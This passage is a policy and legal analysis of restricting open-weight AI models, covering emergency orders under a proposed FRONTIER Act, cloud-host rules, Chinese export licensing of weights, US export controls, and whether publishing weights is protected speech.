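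After a model's release, cloud hosts are the most useful target for restrictions, because most users of the largest models depend on them. An American rule against selling access to K3 would lead most of its American users to switch to something else, but it would not apply to a customer who rented bare processors and loaded the files privately. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the November rule on Chinese companies' remote use of chips, issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires suppliers and foreign data centres to check their customers. Its threshold equals the computing power of roughly 750 Nvidia H100 processors, which suits a rule about training, but a server that runs K3 has a few per cent of that power.

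Businesses mostly comply because they could lose contracts and licences. Some recent evidence supports Amodei's objection that attackers would ignore a ban. Ding and Anderson report CrowdStrike's finding that hackers used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

### An emergency order against a copied model

Suppose an American company trains a model above the FRONTIER Act's threshold and publishes the weights. Two weeks later, thousands of people have the files, a dozen hosts in the United States, Germany and Singapore sell access, and hobbyists have posted versions with the safety refusals removed. Government testers then find that the model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen.

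Section 8 of the bill would normally require the Secretary of Commerce to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the fault, but the Secretary could skip both and act the same day if the danger was too close. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide the case. A final order would need a full written finding and last 90 days, so the two orders together could last 135 days. The Secretary could then renew the final order on fresh findings. Violating an order would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring ten years in prison.

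The developer would comply by closing its download page and paid service, and it could not release an improved version without permission. The order binds the company, its affiliates, and anyone who knows of the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them. American courts use nearly the same words for injunctions and have long refused to apply them to third parties who act independently. A host with a contract to sell the model would probably have to stop, but a host that simply downloaded the files probably would not, and neither would the hobbyists.

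An order would cover modified copies of the banned model and later models trained largely on its outputs. These clauses extend the order to more models but not to more people. A hobbyist in Ohio who removed the banned model's refusals would therefore have a model covered by the order without breaking any rule.

The Secretary could get round this by issuing a separate order against a cloud company that has trained a frontier model of its own. The bill lets the Secretary suspend "a frontier developer's" deployment of a frontier model, and its wording does not require that the developer trained that particular model. Such orders could not reach a specialist host that has trained no models, or the hosts in Singapore. Whether the hosts in Germany were restricted would depend on what the European Commission did under the AI Act.

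The legal basis for the order could also weaken as copies of the file spread. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer's own conduct would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk, and the developer could argue that reopening its page would change nothing because anyone can get the file elsewhere. Congress could fix much of this flaw by letting the Secretary issue orders to any large commercial host, but higher fines on the developer would not help.

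### When developers abroad keep publishing

Kimi K3 probably falls below the bill's threshold, and every other Chinese model may too. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations. Even with a lower threshold, a company in Beijing with no American assets could ignore a fine, so the US government would have to act against American hosts and customers.

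A rule that binds only American developers matters most when an American model would be the first open model with a dangerous capability. If an American company were ready to publish such a model three months before any Chinese company, a ban would delay open access to that capability by about three months.

In the invented hospital example, if a release added four successful attacks a year, a three-month delay would prevent one. Preventing one attack has some value, but it may not justify denying the model to every legitimate user. A delay is more valuable when the possible harm is very large or defenders have a specific job to finish in that time. The delay might also last longer than three months, because foreign developers would have no published weights to learn from.

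### What Beijing lets out

The argument that foreign models will always fill the gap assumes that China keeps publishing them. The usual evidence for this is Xi Jinping's endorsement of open source in July. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that the same speech called for "security and controllability" and thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance the two. Days earlier, the Commerce Ministry had met leading developers to discuss limiting foreign access, and two people familiar with the talks said any limits might apply only to future models.

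On 16 October the ministry published a draft that would require a licence to export the core technology of the strongest models, including their weights. The draft covers a model that meets any of three tests:

- at least 10^26 training operations
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- a place in the global top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety

No released Chinese model was thought to meet the first test by 20 October, but ChinaTalk counts four that meet the second, including Kimi K3. The top-ten test is vague because the draft names no ranking body, and a model might pass by ranking in the top ten on one narrow measure.

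China's proposed export rules make some concessions to open release. Technology that is already public is exempt, which gives developers a reason to publish before the rules are final. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the government also promises streamlined procedures, such as automatic licences, for exports involving open-source technology. Foreigners could still use a covered model through an app or online service, but installing it on servers abroad would count as an export. In *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns companies not to treat these concessions as exemptions until the final rules appear.

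Since 16 October, companies have had to register before transferring or licensing listed technology abroad, which the law firm says includes licensing model weights. It is less clear whether publishing weights for anyone to download also counts. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may mean open releases. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, 19 days after the registration requirement took effect.

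So registration has not stopped Chinese open-weight releases, but Beijing could now use it to do so. Developers are also becoming more careful. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. If Beijing began refusing licences, American restrictions would delay attackers for longer, but they would also cost American buyers more because the cheapest alternatives would stop improving.

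### Export controls and published weights

U.S. export law has long excluded published information from its controls. The Commerce Department's regulations generally do not cover technology or software that anyone can obtain and share without restriction.

The January 2025 rule kept that principle when it required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) notes that the exemption for published weights could depend on the terms of the model's own licence. The rule also exempted closed models built on published ones with only modest extra training, and any closed model trained with less computing than the most powerful published model. Under this last exemption, a single very large open release could have freed many closed models from control.

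Under the rule, a company would have needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in Brazil, but not to post them for the entire world. The exemption for published weights made sense if open models stayed behind closed ones and their benefits outweighed the risk, but it left the government with no power over the release of an open model that didn't meet those conditions.

BIS issued the document formally removing the rule, including its control on model weights, eighteen months after the Trump administration dropped it. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the replacement concentrates on access to chips. China now has a draft licence requirement for model weights, at the same 10^26 threshold that the US abandoned.

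### Whether publishing weights is speech

A future administration could try to control published weights by narrowing the exemption, as officials did with encryption software in the 1990s. Two people sued over those limits, and their cases are the closest American precedents.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to post the source code of an encryption program online. In 1999 a federal appeals court panel ruled in *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* that the code was speech, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The panel struck down the government's licensing system for such code as a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get permission before they speak, because officials had almost unlimited discretion, no firm deadline and no duty to defend a refusal promptly in court. The full court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion.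 Before any rehearing, the government relaxed its rules to let people publish encryption source code if they notified officials.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The government let him export a printed textbook chapter containing such code but required a licence to export the same code electronically. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, then sent the case back because the export rules had changed. Neither case produced a final decision on how far the government may restrict the export of code.

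Weights have a weaker claim to protection as speech than source code does. A programmer can learn a method by reading source code, but nobody can read 2.8 trillion numbers that way. The Bernstein panel itself stressed that much software is not expressive. On this view, a file of weights is closer to a machine than to a book, and a ban on distributing it regulates conduct rather than speech.

Supporters of open release have good arguments that publishing weights is speech. The Supreme Court held in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) that creating and sharing information is speech, in a case about data on doctors' prescriptions, which, like weights, is not very expressive. Researchers publish weights so that others can check their findings, and developers choose what a model will discuss and how, much as an editor does. In May 2025, however, a Florida judge declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit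 against Character.AI, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. No appeals court appears to have ruled on weights themselves.

If weights are speech, the outcome depends largely on how strictly a court reviews the rule. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government needs an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and its rule must not restrict much more speech than necessary. Strict scrutiny, which applies to rules based on content, requires a compelling interest and the narrowest workable means. The government's best precedent for a ban on publishing weights is *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it. The court applied intermediate scrutiny because the order targeted what the program did.

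A court would probably apply a less demanding test to a limit based on the number of training operations, since that limit doesn't depend on what information a model can convey. A rule against models that explain how to make pathogens is more carefully targeted, but it does depend on that information, so a court might apply strict scrutiny. The rule might still pass, because preventing mass death is plainly a compelling interest and the rule would cover few models.

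Procedure may matter more. If weights are speech, the review process in Section 8 is the weakest part of the FRONTIER Act. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a censor to decide quickly and then go to court to justify any ban. Section 8 would instead leave the developer to sue after a final order, which would stay in force unless the judge decided otherwise. A court generally could not review a provisional order, although it could hear a claim that the section or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional.

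### Rules on buying and using

A government that declines to buy a model restricts nobody's speech, so the order removing DeepSeek from civilian agencies is easier to defend legally than a publication ban. Rules on use are too. For example, a regulator could forbid power companies to let any untested model control equipment, and that rule would concern grid safety rather than speech.

Forbidding private citizens to download Chinese weights would raise a free-speech question. Foreign developers abroad have no First Amendment rights, but Americans have a right to receive ideas from other countries, which the Supreme Court recognised in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) when it struck down limits on mail containing communist propaganda. In January 2025 the court upheld the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or leave the American market, mainly because the app could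 collect data on 170 million Americans. A model running on the user's own computer sends no data to its developer, so the government would need another reason for a ban, such as the danger of hidden flaws.

The administration considered sanctions among other options in July, but the emergency law behind most sanctions does not let a president block trade in "information or informational materials". A federal judge relied on that limit in 2020 to stop President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. Courts have not settled whether model weights count as such materials. Congress could avoid the problem by passing a specific law, as it later did for TikTok.

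### Futile, or due earlier

Many supporters of open release conclude that restriction is futile because nobody can recall released files and foreign companies will publish their own models, so the burden falls on people who obey the law. Supporters of testing reply that if nothing works well after release, models have to be tested beforehand.

The argument that restrictions are futile is strong against banning a model that matches one already online. It is much weaker when one developer holds the only copy of a new and dangerous model, because a rule can still work then. It is also incomplete, because even after release a government can reach most ordinary use of the largest models through the services that host them.

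But a compulsory test with a power to block publication is the kind of prior restraint that the Bernstein panel rejected. OpenAI's plan avoids this problem by letting the developer publish after a bad result, so the public is warned but the weights are still released. A law that can stop a release would be more likely to survive a court challenge if it gave testers a short deadline and required the government to sue within days of a failed test and prove the danger to a judge. Anthropic's option of having an agency go to court for each remedy comes close to this.
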